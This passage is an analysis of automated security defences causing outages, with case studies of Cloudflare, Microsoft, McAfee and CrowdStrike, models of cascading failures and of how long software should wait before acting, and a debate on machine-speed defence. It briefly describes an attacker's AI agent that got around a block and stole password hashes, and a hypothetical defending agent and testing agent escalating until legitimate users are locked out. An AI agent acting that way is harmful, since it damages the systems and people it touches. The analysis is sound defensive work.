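Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, 21 of them from public incident reports and one from inside Twitter. According to slides for the conference talk (Huang, 2022), the search covered more than 600 public reports, which would make metastable failures about 3.5 per cent of them. They account for a larger share of the worst outages, causing at least 4 of 15 major ones at Amazon Web Services in a decade. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Retries sustained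 over half of the failures. Engineers shed load, for instance by dropping requests, in over 55 per cent of cases.

The counts are rough. Companies publish reports mainly on serious incidents and often leave out details, and Huang and colleagues mark some of their cases as only plausibly metastable. The triggers they list include configuration changes, software bugs, load spikes and a power loss, but they don't describe any trigger as a mistaken security block. The evidence for sustained overload is good, but the idea that an autonomous defence could start such an overload relies on the similarity between a block and any other sudden loss of capacity.

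### Loops between automated systems

A retry loop needs only one busy server and one program that resends requests too soon. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to any set of automated components that try to correct themselves. The paper gives each component a measure of how far it is from a healthy state, such as the number of requests waiting at a server. A component's actions never increase its own measure, but they may increase a neighbour's or prevent it from falling. If such effects form a closed loop, the system has what the paper calls a metastable fault, and each component's attempt to recover can keep the next one from recovering.

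In one simulation, a server could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30, while a second program resent any request still unanswered after four steps. A short surge of new requests did no lasting harm. After a more severe surge, the backlog grew without limit because the server spent its time on repeats of requests it had already answered. Making the program wait longer after each failed attempt prevented this, as did having the server handle original requests before repeats. Neither change required more capacity. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues prove that a metastable failure requires a fault of this kind, but a system can have the fault and never fail, depending on the order in which its components act.

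The loop can also cause repeated swings instead of overload. They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the software managing a group of servers repeatedly raised and lowered the number of active ones. Something similar could happen at the hospital. A management program detects that a server is missing and starts a replacement. The replacement has no history and contacts dozens of machines to copy their data, so the detector isolates it. The management program then starts another, and the cycle repeats even though both programs are working as their designers intended.

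Atish Dash, a security consultant writing for ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, describes a hypothetical organisation that runs two autonomous agents. One defends the network, and the other tests it by behaving like an attacker. The defending agent mistakes the end-of-quarter financial backup, a large and fast data transfer, for an attack and revokes the administrator's credentials. The testing agent detects the revocation and tries to keep its foothold by guessing passwords, scanning the network and attempting to gain higher privileges. The defending agent treats this activity as confirmation of an attack and restricts more accounts. The testing agent then increases its efforts, and the cycle continues until legitimate users are locked out.

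The first step is an ordinary false positive on a rare event, the kind a short training window produces. The second step is weaker because Dash doesn't say why revoking an administrator's credentials would matter to the testing agent. It would matter only if the testing agent had been using that account or took the revocation as a sign that the defender had found it. The loop also assumes that the defending agent can't recognise its own organisation's test. Dash proposes a circuit breaker that hands control to a person if the defending agent revokes more than a set number of accounts within a set time. This would end the loop even if nobody knew what caused it.

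Simulations of networked agents are more specific, though they don't model cyber defence itself. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) models a telephone network run by 15 AI agents that use 30 software tools from three vendors. Each tool has a trust score out of 100, and the system restricts tools whose scores fall too low. When one tool starts to misbehave, distrust spreads to the tools that depend on it, which also lose points because they may be working from bad data.

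The researchers, who work at the telecoms company Ericsson, limited the spread in advance. The penalty halves at every step, so a loss of 20 points becomes 10, then 5, then 2.5, and it stops after three steps. A tool that loses trust in this way can't set off a new round of penalties. In 1,000 simulated runs of 72 hours, 51.6 per cent of events did not spread at all and 85.4 per cent stopped within two steps. None went beyond three steps because the design made that impossible, so the simulations don't show how far distrust would spread among agents without such a limit.

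Sharma and colleagues' check on accuracy is more useful. In 200 further runs, the spreading penalties caught 91.7 per cent of the tools that had gone wrong, but 31.7 per cent of the tools restricted this way were still working properly. They consider this acceptable because they think it is safer to restrict a tool that might soon fail than to leave a bad one running. The argument is weaker in a hospital, where the restricted tool might be the one that sends blood results to the wards.

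With stronger damping, each event affected fewer tools, but a larger share of the restrictions were mistaken. When penalties kept 10 to 30 per cent of their size at each step, an event affected 0.18 to 0.29 further tools on average, and about 37 per cent of the restrictions were mistaken. When penalties kept 70 to 90 per cent, an event affected 0.55 to 0.64 further tools, and between 19.5 and 25.2 per cent of the restrictions were mistaken. Multiplying the number of tools affected by the share of mistakes suggests that strong damping still produced slightly fewer mistaken restrictions per event, because it produced far fewer restrictions overall.

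Each of these chains began with a tool that really had gone wrong. If the first judgment had been wrong, as it was with the radiology server, the system would have passed penalties on to the tools that depended on the first one, lowering trust in them because of a fault that didn't exist.

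## Cases in which security systems did the damage

The examples of spreading errors so far come mostly from models and from the invented hospital. On real networks, security products and services have caused several large outages since 2010, and some of the companies responsible have published detailed accounts. These companies have reasons to play down the harm, but they know the technical causes better than any outsider. Readers can use their accounts to check each outage for four links of the chain: a wrong judgment by a learned detector, automatic enforcement, rapid spread and a late human response.

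### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up the sites and filtering out hostile traffic. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score every request by how likely it is to come from an automated program. Customers decide in advance how to act on the scores by writing rules, such as one that blocks likely bots.

The model evaluates each request using features listed in a file. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in the database used to generate the file.

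Engineers made the change at 11:05 UTC to improve the database's security and reliability. The database keeps its data in underlying tables, which users normally reach through a second set of tables. Before the change, a request for a list of columns returned only those in the second set. The change gave users explicit access to the underlying tables, so the same request returned the columns of both sets. The program that built the feature file did not specify a set in its request, so it copied the duplicate columns into the file.

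The bot software had room for 200 features, well above the 60 or so that it normally used, but the new file contained more than 200. (Cloudflare also writes that the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so one of its figures must be loose.)

The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles each request, a customer was using. On the new version, the oversized file crashed the software and visitors saw an error page. The old version kept running but wrongly gave all traffic a score of zero. A low score indicates a bot, so customers' rules against bots began to block legitimate visitors. Customers on the old version whose rules didn't use the scores saw no effect.

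The precision of a rule that blocked every low score fell to the share of bots in the traffic. If bots made 30 per cent of the requests to a shop's website, 70 per cent of the blocked requests would have come from real people, however accurate the model had been that morning. Cloudflare acknowledges large numbers of false positives but gives no count.

Staff had trouble diagnosing the fault because it kept disappearing. Cloudflare was updating its database servers gradually, and the file was faulty only if the query happened to run on an updated part of the database. If a good file followed a bad one five minutes later, the whole network would recover until the next bad file. With half the database updated, for example, the network would switch between working and failing about every ten minutes on average. Internal errors rarely behave like this, so the team began to suspect an attack.

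Then Cloudflare's status page went down too, although it was hosted entirely outside Cloudflare's network. This was a coincidence, but it led some of the team to believe that an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page. In the company's internal chat, staff worried that the failures might be part of a recent series of attacks by Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices that floods its targets with traffic.

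Engineers usually release a change gradually so that a mistake affects only a few machines. Here the gradual release gave little protection, because one updated part of the database could produce a file that went to every machine in the network. The gradual release also made the fault intermittent and so harder to recognise.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
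| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors (elsewhere in its report, Cloudflare gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 | Staff begin to investigate |
| 11:35 | Staff open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Staff route two internal services around the failing proxy, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the bot file is the cause |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the production and distribution of new files |
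| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Almost three hours passed between the automated detection at 11:31 and the fix at 14:30. Staff took two hours and six minutes to find the cause. The earliest symptom appeared in Workers KV, a data store that depended on the proxy, so staff tried to repair that service by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. They spent the remaining 53 minutes working on several possible repairs, testing an older version of the file and sending it out. Between the first errors and 14:24, the automated system could have produced about 35 new feature files.

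The failure also kept customers who weren't already logged in from opening Cloudflare's dashboard, where they change their settings. The login page uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile had stopped loading. These customers could not use the dashboard to switch off a rule that was turning away visitors.

After Cloudflare restored the correct file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard again from 14:40 to 15:30, until engineers increased its capacity. This was a small example of an overload outlasting its cause. During the outage, Cloudflare's diagnostic software also slowed the traffic that was still getting through, because it used large amounts of processing power to record details of each error.

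Outside measurements support Cloudflare's account. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, recorded failures from about 11:30. The errors showed that Cloudflare's servers were failing to process requests, not that visitors were failing to reach them.

The old proxy's failure most resembled the false alarm at the hospital, because a learned detector gave wrong scores and automatic rules acted on them. But the zeros came from a software fault, not from a model that had mislearned how bots or people behave. The rules treated the zeros as evidence of bots even though the model had made no judgment. A model that had mislearned normal traffic might have been harder to diagnose, because its scores would have looked plausible and there would have been no oversized file or crash to point to the cause.

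### The Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025

Microsoft's cloud directory, Entra ID, can look for signs that someone has stolen an account's credentials and raise the account's risk level when it finds them. Access policies can then block the account automatically.

On 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs contained some users' refresh tokens. A refresh token keeps a user logged in without another password check, so anyone who obtained one might be able to use the account. Microsoft normally logs only information about the tokens, not the tokens themselves. It corrected the logging and invalidated the logged tokens as a precaution.

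When Microsoft invalidated the tokens, Entra generated alerts that users' credentials might have leaked, and some of those users lost access to their accounts. At worst, they should have had to log in again. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) quotes at length the statement in which Microsoft explained this to customers. The company had found no sign that anyone had used the tokens without permission.

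The article's author, who administers an organisation's Microsoft accounts, was among those locked out. A component called MACE Credential Revocation first appeared in the organisation's log at 05:00:42 on Saturday 19 April. At 05:01 UTC, it changed a setting on the author's account that forced a new login. Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, then blocked the author's sign-in because Entra had flagged the account as at risk.

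In its statement, Microsoft placed the alerts between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, a day after the entry in the administrator's log. The statement and the log conflict about that account. The time of day matches, so Microsoft may have written the wrong date.

Administrators and Microsoft also explained the cause differently. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025), many administrators blamed MACE, which they took to be a new detector of leaked passwords. Some affected accounts had passwords that their owners used nowhere else, which made a real leak unlikely. In its statement, Microsoft attributed the problem to the token invalidation and did not mention MACE. The two explanations could both be true if Microsoft used MACE to invalidate the tokens, but Microsoft has not confirmed this.

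Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many accounts the false alerts affected. The article reports one in its author's organisation, and an administrator on Reddit described about half a dozen in another. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to TechRadar that the company had generated the alerts by mistake and notified all affected customers, but gave no number. Microsoft had said the logged tokens belonged to a small percentage of users, which could be many people in a service of this size.

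At first, Microsoft's service health page showed no problem with Entra, and support staff told one administrator that the cause was a regional outage. But the lockout was easier to reverse than a crashed computer. One user who wrote about the lockout regained access by resetting the password, despite suspecting that the warning was false.

This case involved a false alarm and automatic blocking, but no sign of a mislearned baseline. The alarm arose because the side effects of a security procedure looked like evidence of stolen credentials. One defensive action did set off another, although people at Microsoft had started the first.

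### McAfee, 21 April 2010

The McAfee case is a clear example of defence software damaging the machines it was supposed to protect. At 6 a.m. Pacific time, McAfee released a routine update to the virus descriptions that its antivirus program used. One description matched svchost.exe, a legitimate file that Windows needs to run many of its services. On machines running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the program identified the file as a virus called W32/Wecorl.a and tried to remove it.

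Machines that lost svchost.exe restarted repeatedly, crashed or lost their network connection, according to a Microsoft alert reproduced in *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* (Newton, 2010). McAfee's central management tool had spread the update quickly through large organisations. It could not undo the damage because the affected machines had lost their network access, as Bruneau (2010) noted in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*. Staff generally had to visit each machine, start it in a limited mode and copy the repair file onto it. One reader who wrote to Bruneau found a way to repair some machines remotely, but only if the antivirus program had not yet deleted or moved svchost.exe.

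A customer started a thread on McAfee's support forum less than an hour after the release. By early afternoon on the American east coast, McAfee had removed the update from its download servers for corporate customers (Krebs on Security, 2010). This kept the faulty update from reaching more machines but did not fix those already down. Two hours later, the support forum was also down, overloaded by visitors.

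McAfee's first statement described "moderate to significant performance issues". Bruneau had meanwhile received reports of networks with thousands of machines down and organisations that had closed until they could repair their machines. Prince (2010) writes in *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* that police in Kentucky reported problems and that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries.

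The number of machines affected is uncertain. In a statement quoted in CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap*, McAfee said the update had affected less than half of one per cent of its business accounts. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions outside guesses as high as 300,000 machines. That is also half a per cent of the 60 million business users McAfee claimed, so the guess may have been calculated from the company's own percentage. Because an account can cover one computer or thousands, the percentage is a poor guide to the number of machines.

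Phys.org's *McAfee* (2010) reported that McAfee blamed a recent change to its quality-testing process. The faulty description was a virus signature, so this was not a mislearned baseline either. But the rest of the chain still occurred. The software identified something legitimate as a threat and acted on many machines at once without human approval, and staff had to repair the damage by hand.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

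CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, also failed on a very large number of Windows machines at once, but for a different reason. Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each machine. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a mismatch that had existed since February. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. The error did no harm while the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the software never looked up the missing value. The test rules all had a wildcard there, and so did the first rules CrowdStrike sent to customers.

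On 19 July, CrowdStrike distributed a rule that checked the twenty-first value in a list. An automatic validator had approved the rule because it was designed for a list with all 21 values. The actual list was shorter, so when the sensor applied the rule, it tried to read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had not released the rule in stages, so it reached customers around the world before anyone could spot the problem on a small group of machines.

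The outage involved 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99 per cent of its level before the update. That figure covers all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, so it does not mean customers had repaired 99 per cent of the crashed machines.

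Falcon uses machine learning, but CrowdStrike describes the rules in this update as separate from its AI models. The sensor also crashed before it could decide whether anything was malicious, whereas McAfee's program mistook a legitimate file for a virus and acted against it. The CrowdStrike outage is therefore good evidence of how quickly a shared fault can spread through security software, but weak evidence about wrong judgments.

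### Microsoft's denial-of-service defence, 30 July 2024

Eleven days later, an automatic defence against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, disrupted Microsoft's own services. During an attack, the defence routes traffic through a system that filters it.

Microsoft first said that an error in its defences had "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it" (The Stack, 2024). Its later review gives a more complicated account, in which the automatic defence absorbed the attack, which lasted from 10:15 to 10:45 UTC, with little effect on customers. Workspot, whose own customers were affected by the outage, reproduces the review in its notice *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024).

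The trouble started an hour after the attack ended, when the defence began returning traffic to its normal routes. A local power failure prevented it from updating the routes at one European site, so traffic within Europe continued to pass through the protection system. That alone would have been harmless, but an unrelated configuration error also sent traffic from outside Europe to the same system, which became congested. Customers in several regions then had slow or failed connections.

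Microsoft's monitoring detected the problem at 11:47, two minutes after it began. Engineers took until 12:55 to confirm the congestion and until 13:58 to remove most of it by rerouting traffic, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Smaller problems continued until 19:43. One network device in Europe kept attracting traffic after the control system had sent it a command to stop, and engineers needed several hours to find it and remove it safely.

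SecurityWeek, citing the BBC, reported that the outage affected water utilities, courts and banks. It also reported that the outage lasted about ten hours, compared with eight in Microsoft's review.

The defence had correctly identified a real attack. The harm came from rolling back an enforcement action, which should have returned everything to normal. An organisation that tests only whether its automatic defences stop attacks would miss such a fault.

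### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare had another outage 17 days after its November failure, while responding to a serious vulnerability in React, widely used software for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall inspects the contents of requests for signs of attack (Cloudflare, 2025). To protect more customers, engineers began to increase the amount it could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

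Cloudflare introduced this change gradually. During the rollout, it noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and decided to turn the tool off because customers' traffic did not depend on it. It made this second change through a system that reaches every server within seconds. It used a kill switch meant for disabling faulty rules quickly, which nobody had used on this type of rule before. Doing so exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years.

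From 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, affected websites returned errors for nearly every request. The failure hit only customers who used both the old proxy and a particular set of firewall rules, but these customers accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, and they reversed the change at 09:11. They recognised the cause far sooner than in November, probably because the errors began immediately after they made the change and did not come and go.

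Cloudflare had decided after November to release such changes more carefully, but it did not finish that work until after this failure. The company was trying to close a security hole quickly, and the damage came from a tool meant to limit damage. As with CrowdStrike, no detector had judged legitimate visitors to be malicious.

### The outages of November 2026

Hurried repairs became a public issue in November 2026, when a series of outages hit American companies and government agencies within a week. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists them by day. Microsoft's Outlook email service failed on Thursday 12 November, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. On Monday, customers of several large banks had trouble reaching their accounts. On Tuesday, several Apple services and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down.

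The broadest claim about patching comes from three unnamed sources. According to a Washington Sun report quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026), they said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI caused that week's widespread outages.

Officials were more cautious in public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the House of Representatives that the outages were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes", a description that covers much more than security patches. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reported that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said companies' patching was causing short-term disruption. But ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push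 to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that Rubio also said the outages had different causes. The ABC headline is therefore stronger than the officials' statements quoted in the article.

The stated causes of individual outages do not clearly support the patching theory. Officials said the FAA's problems began when workers replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a site in Arkansas, and the new connection flooded an older system with data. That was an equipment upgrade, not a security patch. ABC News reported that JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug" and Apple an "internal update". Either could have involved a security patch, but these descriptions are too vague to show whether it did.

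Outside experts were divided over the patching explanation. Arun Sundararajan of New York University found it plausible because organisations can now find flaws much faster than they can fix them. Vasant Dhar, also at the university, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond the general statement that patches had caused outages.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times. More patches could mean more outages even if engineers took as much care over each one. If each fix had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure, a rate invented for illustration, 60 fixes would have about a 6 per cent chance of causing at least one, and 1,200 would have about a 70 per cent chance. This calculation is not evidence that patches caused these particular outages.

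None of the explanations given so far involves defence software mistaking legitimate activity for an attack and blocking it. At most, these outages suggest that people may break systems when they have to repair them in a hurry, which is a drawback of faster security work but a different problem from autonomous enforcement.

### Which links were present

The table covers the six earlier cases. It counts the human response as late if most of the harm lasted longer than an hour.

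| Case | Wrong learned judgment | Automatic enforcement | Rapid spread | Late human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, April 2010 | No, a faulty virus signature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No, a crash | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft denial-of-service defence, July 2024 | No, the attack was real | Partly, it rerouted traffic | Yes, as congestion | Yes |
| Microsoft Entra, April 2025 | No evidence of one | Yes | Yes, but scale unknown | Unclear |
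| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Partly, wrong scores from a learned detector | Yes, for some customers on the old proxy | Yes | Yes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | No, a programming error | No | Yes | No |

None of the six cases clearly contains all four links. Cloudflare's November outage comes closest, but it qualifies only if a score of zero counts as a learned judgment even though the model never properly calculated it. No case involves a baseline that misrepresented normal activity because of drift, bad training data or poisoning.

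The public cases do not show that failures caused by a mislearned baseline are rare. Companies rarely publish a detailed report unless an outage affects many outside customers, and most of these cases became public because a shared product or service failed in many organisations at once. But a baseline usually describes one organisation's network. If a mislearned baseline shut down a single hospital's servers, the hospital might record only that its security software had malfunctioned, and outsiders might never learn what the software had mistaken for an attack.

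## How fast defence must act, and when people can still intervene

Cloudflare's staff needed more than two hours to find the cause of the November 2025 outage, and some attacks finish in less time. An organisation deciding whether its software may act alone has to compare how fast an attack spreads, how fast a wrong action spreads, and how long people need to notice a mistake, diagnose it and override the software.

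### How fast attacks move

The classic fast attack is Slammer, a worm from 2003. According to *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026), the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes.

Suppose a worm spread at that rate through the hospital group's 10,000 machines, starting from one. In a standard epidemic model, growth slows as the worm runs out of new machines, and the number infected after t seconds is

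n(t) = 10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 2^(−t/8.5))

That gives about 12 infected machines after 30 seconds, 130 after a minute and 6,400 after two minutes. Software that stopped the worm after 30 seconds would save nearly all the machines, while a technician who took two minutes would save little more than a third. Slammer's rate is for the whole internet, and a worm inside one organisation might spread much more slowly, but even at a tenth of that speed it would infect 6,400 machines in 20 minutes.

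Most intruders, unlike worms, get into one machine, look around and then move on to another. Security companies measure breakout time, which is how long an attacker takes to get from the first foothold to a second machine or a more privileged account. CrowdStrike's average for 2025, which Hutchins quotes, was 29 minutes, and its fastest case took 27 seconds. Breakout is only the start of the spread, so a team that contains an intruder after 40 minutes may still lose just a few machines. But breakout time is counted from the break-in, so the team has less time to respond if the first alarm comes later.

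AI agents have made breakout time a less useful measure. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an agent that an attacker ran inside the network of an Argentine healthcare organisation. Firewalls or access controls blocked the agent's first attempt. Twenty-nine seconds later, it tried another method against the domain controller, the server that checks passwords on a Windows network. Seventeen minutes after that, it had copied five password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse. The block had given the defenders less than 18 minutes to prevent the theft. The same attacker compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations.

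CrowdStrike could study this attacker and three others because all four had left their tools in open directories, so the sample may over-represent careless attackers. The company is now moving away from breakout time as a measure, and Columbus finds no agreement on what should replace it. In September 2026, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that agents were running full intrusions in minutes and that the company had tracked 26 such adversaries in 30 days (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). CrowdStrike sells defences against these attacks, and outsiders cannot inspect the data behind its breakout times.

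Defenders have only slightly more time to repair a known flaw. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) covers exploited flaws that had published, working attack code. Attackers used 91 per cent of them within 48 hours, and the fastest within 35 minutes. The figure leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, so it doesn't mean that attackers rush to use every published flaw. It also supports faster patching rather than faster isolation, and hurried patching has its own risks.

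### How fast mistakes spread, and how long people take

A wrong rule can spread faster than the Slammer worm did, because a worm has to find each new machine, while a defence product is already connected to all the machines it protects. Cloudflare's December 2025 change reached all of its servers within seconds.

A cascade that starts from one mistake builds more slowly. In the earlier example, each wrong isolation caused 1.2 more on average, with a minute between rounds, so the expected total was 32 machines after ten minutes and about 1,400 after half an hour. Staff who stepped in during the first ten minutes could prevent most of the harm, but they would have only a few dozen scattered faults as evidence, and some would look like ordinary breakdowns.

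| Clock | Fast example | Slower example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds | Average breakout took 29 minutes in 2025 |
| Wrong action | A Cloudflare change reached every server within seconds | An invented cascade reached 1,400 machines in half an hour |
| People | Cloudflare's staff reversed the December 2025 change 24 minutes after errors began | Cloudflare's staff took over two hours to find the cause of the November 2025 outage |

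Detection took up little of the time in these outages. When Microsoft's denial-of-service defence caused congestion in July 2024, monitoring detected a problem within two minutes, but engineers needed another 68 minutes to confirm what it was. Faster detection would have saved them at most two minutes. These large companies also have engineers on duty around the clock, whereas the hospital has one technician, who is asleep at home. However, companies write detailed reports about their worst outages, so the published cases probably overstate how long a typical mistake lasts.

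### How long the software should wait

Waiting gives an attack more time, but it also gives evidence of a mistake more time to appear. A simple model, for illustration only, puts the two together. As in the action rule, p is the probability that the alarm is real and F is the cost of a wrong action. Let a be the damage a real attack does per minute. T is the time scale on which waiting exposes an error: after T minutes, about 37 per cent of errors remain undiscovered, and after 2T about 14 per cent. If the software waits d minutes and then acts unless someone has found an error, the expected loss is

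L(d) = p a d + (1 − p) F exp(−d/T)

The first term grows steadily with the delay, while the second shrinks, quickly at first and then more slowly. The best delay is the point where one more minute of waiting costs as much as it saves:

d = T ln[(1 − p)F / (p a T)]

If that is negative, the software should act at once.

| Situation | p | a | F | T (minutes) | Best delay (minutes) | Expected loss at best delay | Expected loss if it acts at once |
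|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attack | 0.5 | 2 | 100 | 10 | 16 | 26 | 50 |
| Fast attack | 0.5 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Fast attack, fast checks | 0.5 | 20 | 100 | 1 | 1.6 | 26 | 50 |
| Fast attack, weak alarm | 0.009 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 9 | 99 |

If there is an even chance that the alarm is real, the software should wait 16 minutes before acting when the attack does 2 units of damage a minute. It should act immediately once the damage reaches 10 units a minute.

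The last row uses the hospital detector's precision of 0.9 per cent. The software should wait 40 minutes even though the possible attack is fast, because the alarm is almost certainly false. Deciding how fast a defence should act therefore requires knowing how often its alarms are right, as well as how fast attacks are.

In the third row, diagnosing errors ten times faster would reduce the expected loss exactly as much as slowing the attack by a factor of ten, because the lowest achievable loss in the model depends only on the product of a and T. Software could speed up diagnosis by looking up the technician's calendar within seconds, and it would need no authority to isolate a machine.

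The model leaves out how a worm's damage grows with every doubling, so the best delay against a worm would be shorter than the formula suggests. It also assumes that the action ends the attack, but the first block in Argentina did not. Finally, it treats F, the harm from a wrong isolation, as fixed, although an isolation that lasts all night does more harm than one that staff reverse in five minutes.

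### The dispute over machine speed

People who want defences to act at machine speed argue that attackers already do. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes AI agents that automate hacking "at machine speed and global scale". Futurescot reports that the British government wants its planned Cyber Shield to use frontier AI to identify and respond to risks nationally. Curt Aubley, who runs the security vendor Sevii, wants software to find and fix intrusions "without waiting for human approval at every step" (*Autonomous AI Defense*, 2026).

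The advocates attach more conditions than their headlines suggest. Aubley would let the software repair low-risk machines by itself but would have staff approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value ones. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, another vendor, argues in Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* that the time teams spend validating and escalating has become a weakness. But Ferguson also wants automated decisions to take account of what depends on each machine, and actions to be narrow, quick to reverse and explainable. The hospital's detector would not meet the first of Ferguson's conditions, because its score of 16 did not include the emergency department.

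Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks the argument rests on marketing. Attackers automated their work decades before generative AI. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet within a day in 1988, and breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared. Hutchins also points out that after an alarm, staff must still confirm it, declare an incident, agree on a response and carry it out, which can take days. If carrying out the response takes 30 minutes, an attacker with the average breakout time of 29 minutes will break out before it is finished, even if software judges the alarm in milliseconds.

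Hutchins mostly recommends prevention. Windows can keep passwords in a protected area where an intruder can't copy them, and can give every machine a different administrator password. Firewalls can block unnecessary connections between workstations. In the delay model, measures like these reduce a, the damage per minute. If they cut it from 20 units to 2, the best delay rises from zero to 16 minutes, which gives people time to look at the alarm.

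Hutchins thinks automatic action is still right for alarms that are rarely false, such as those for software copying stored passwords. These should immediately trigger isolation of the machine and lock the account, because staff can reconnect a machine afterwards but, Hutchins argues, "can't un-ransom a network". Ordinary security products can already do this without generative AI.

That argument is good for a laptop but weaker for the login server, which a backlog of retries may overload as soon as staff reconnect it. Hutchins also asks what any single employee could do in a few minutes that would outweigh the damage from ransomware. At most companies the answer is probably nothing, but a hospital's emergency department is an exception.

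The flyingpenguin blog post *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* accepts these remedies but criticises the reasoning behind them. It objects that Hutchins trusts CrowdStrike's breakout times but dismisses the same company's figure of an 89 per cent rise in attacks by AI-enabled attackers. Hutchins also omits the case of an amateur in Addis Ababa who used commercial AI tools to breach at least 14 companies.

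Hutchins's claim that AI-run attacks are extremely rare is now harder to defend. In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But it also found that none of the weaknesses involved were new, which supports Hutchins's advice on prevention.

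Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, agrees with the advocates that AI helps attackers but doubts that defenders can use it in the same way. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) opens with the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political. An attacker's agent can tell when it has succeeded, because the stolen password works or the malware connects to its owner, but a defender's agent often has no such signal. Designers of reinforcement-learning defenders face the same difficulty when they define a reward.

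Attackers also usually lose little when an attack fails, while a failed defensive action affects a live system. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives Chismon's examples of a patch that takes down remote access and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's systems and a defensive blunder that does the same.

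*Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's summary of the same post, adds everyday obstacles that faster software does not remove: paying for a new server, finding a time to patch, and getting a firewall change approved when nobody knows what it might break. Chismon suggests starting with AI that advises people, for example by summarising threat reports, and judging any further automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

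Chismon's argument works better for some defensive actions than for others. Isolating a laptop that is copying stored passwords has a fairly clear result and does little harm if it is a mistake. In the delay model, that case might have p = 0.95, F = 5, a = 2 and T = 10, so the software should act at once. A firewall change based on weak evidence might have p = 0.1 and F = 1,000 with the same a and T, which makes the best delay about an hour. Hutchins and Chismon could both be right, because they mostly have different actions in mind.

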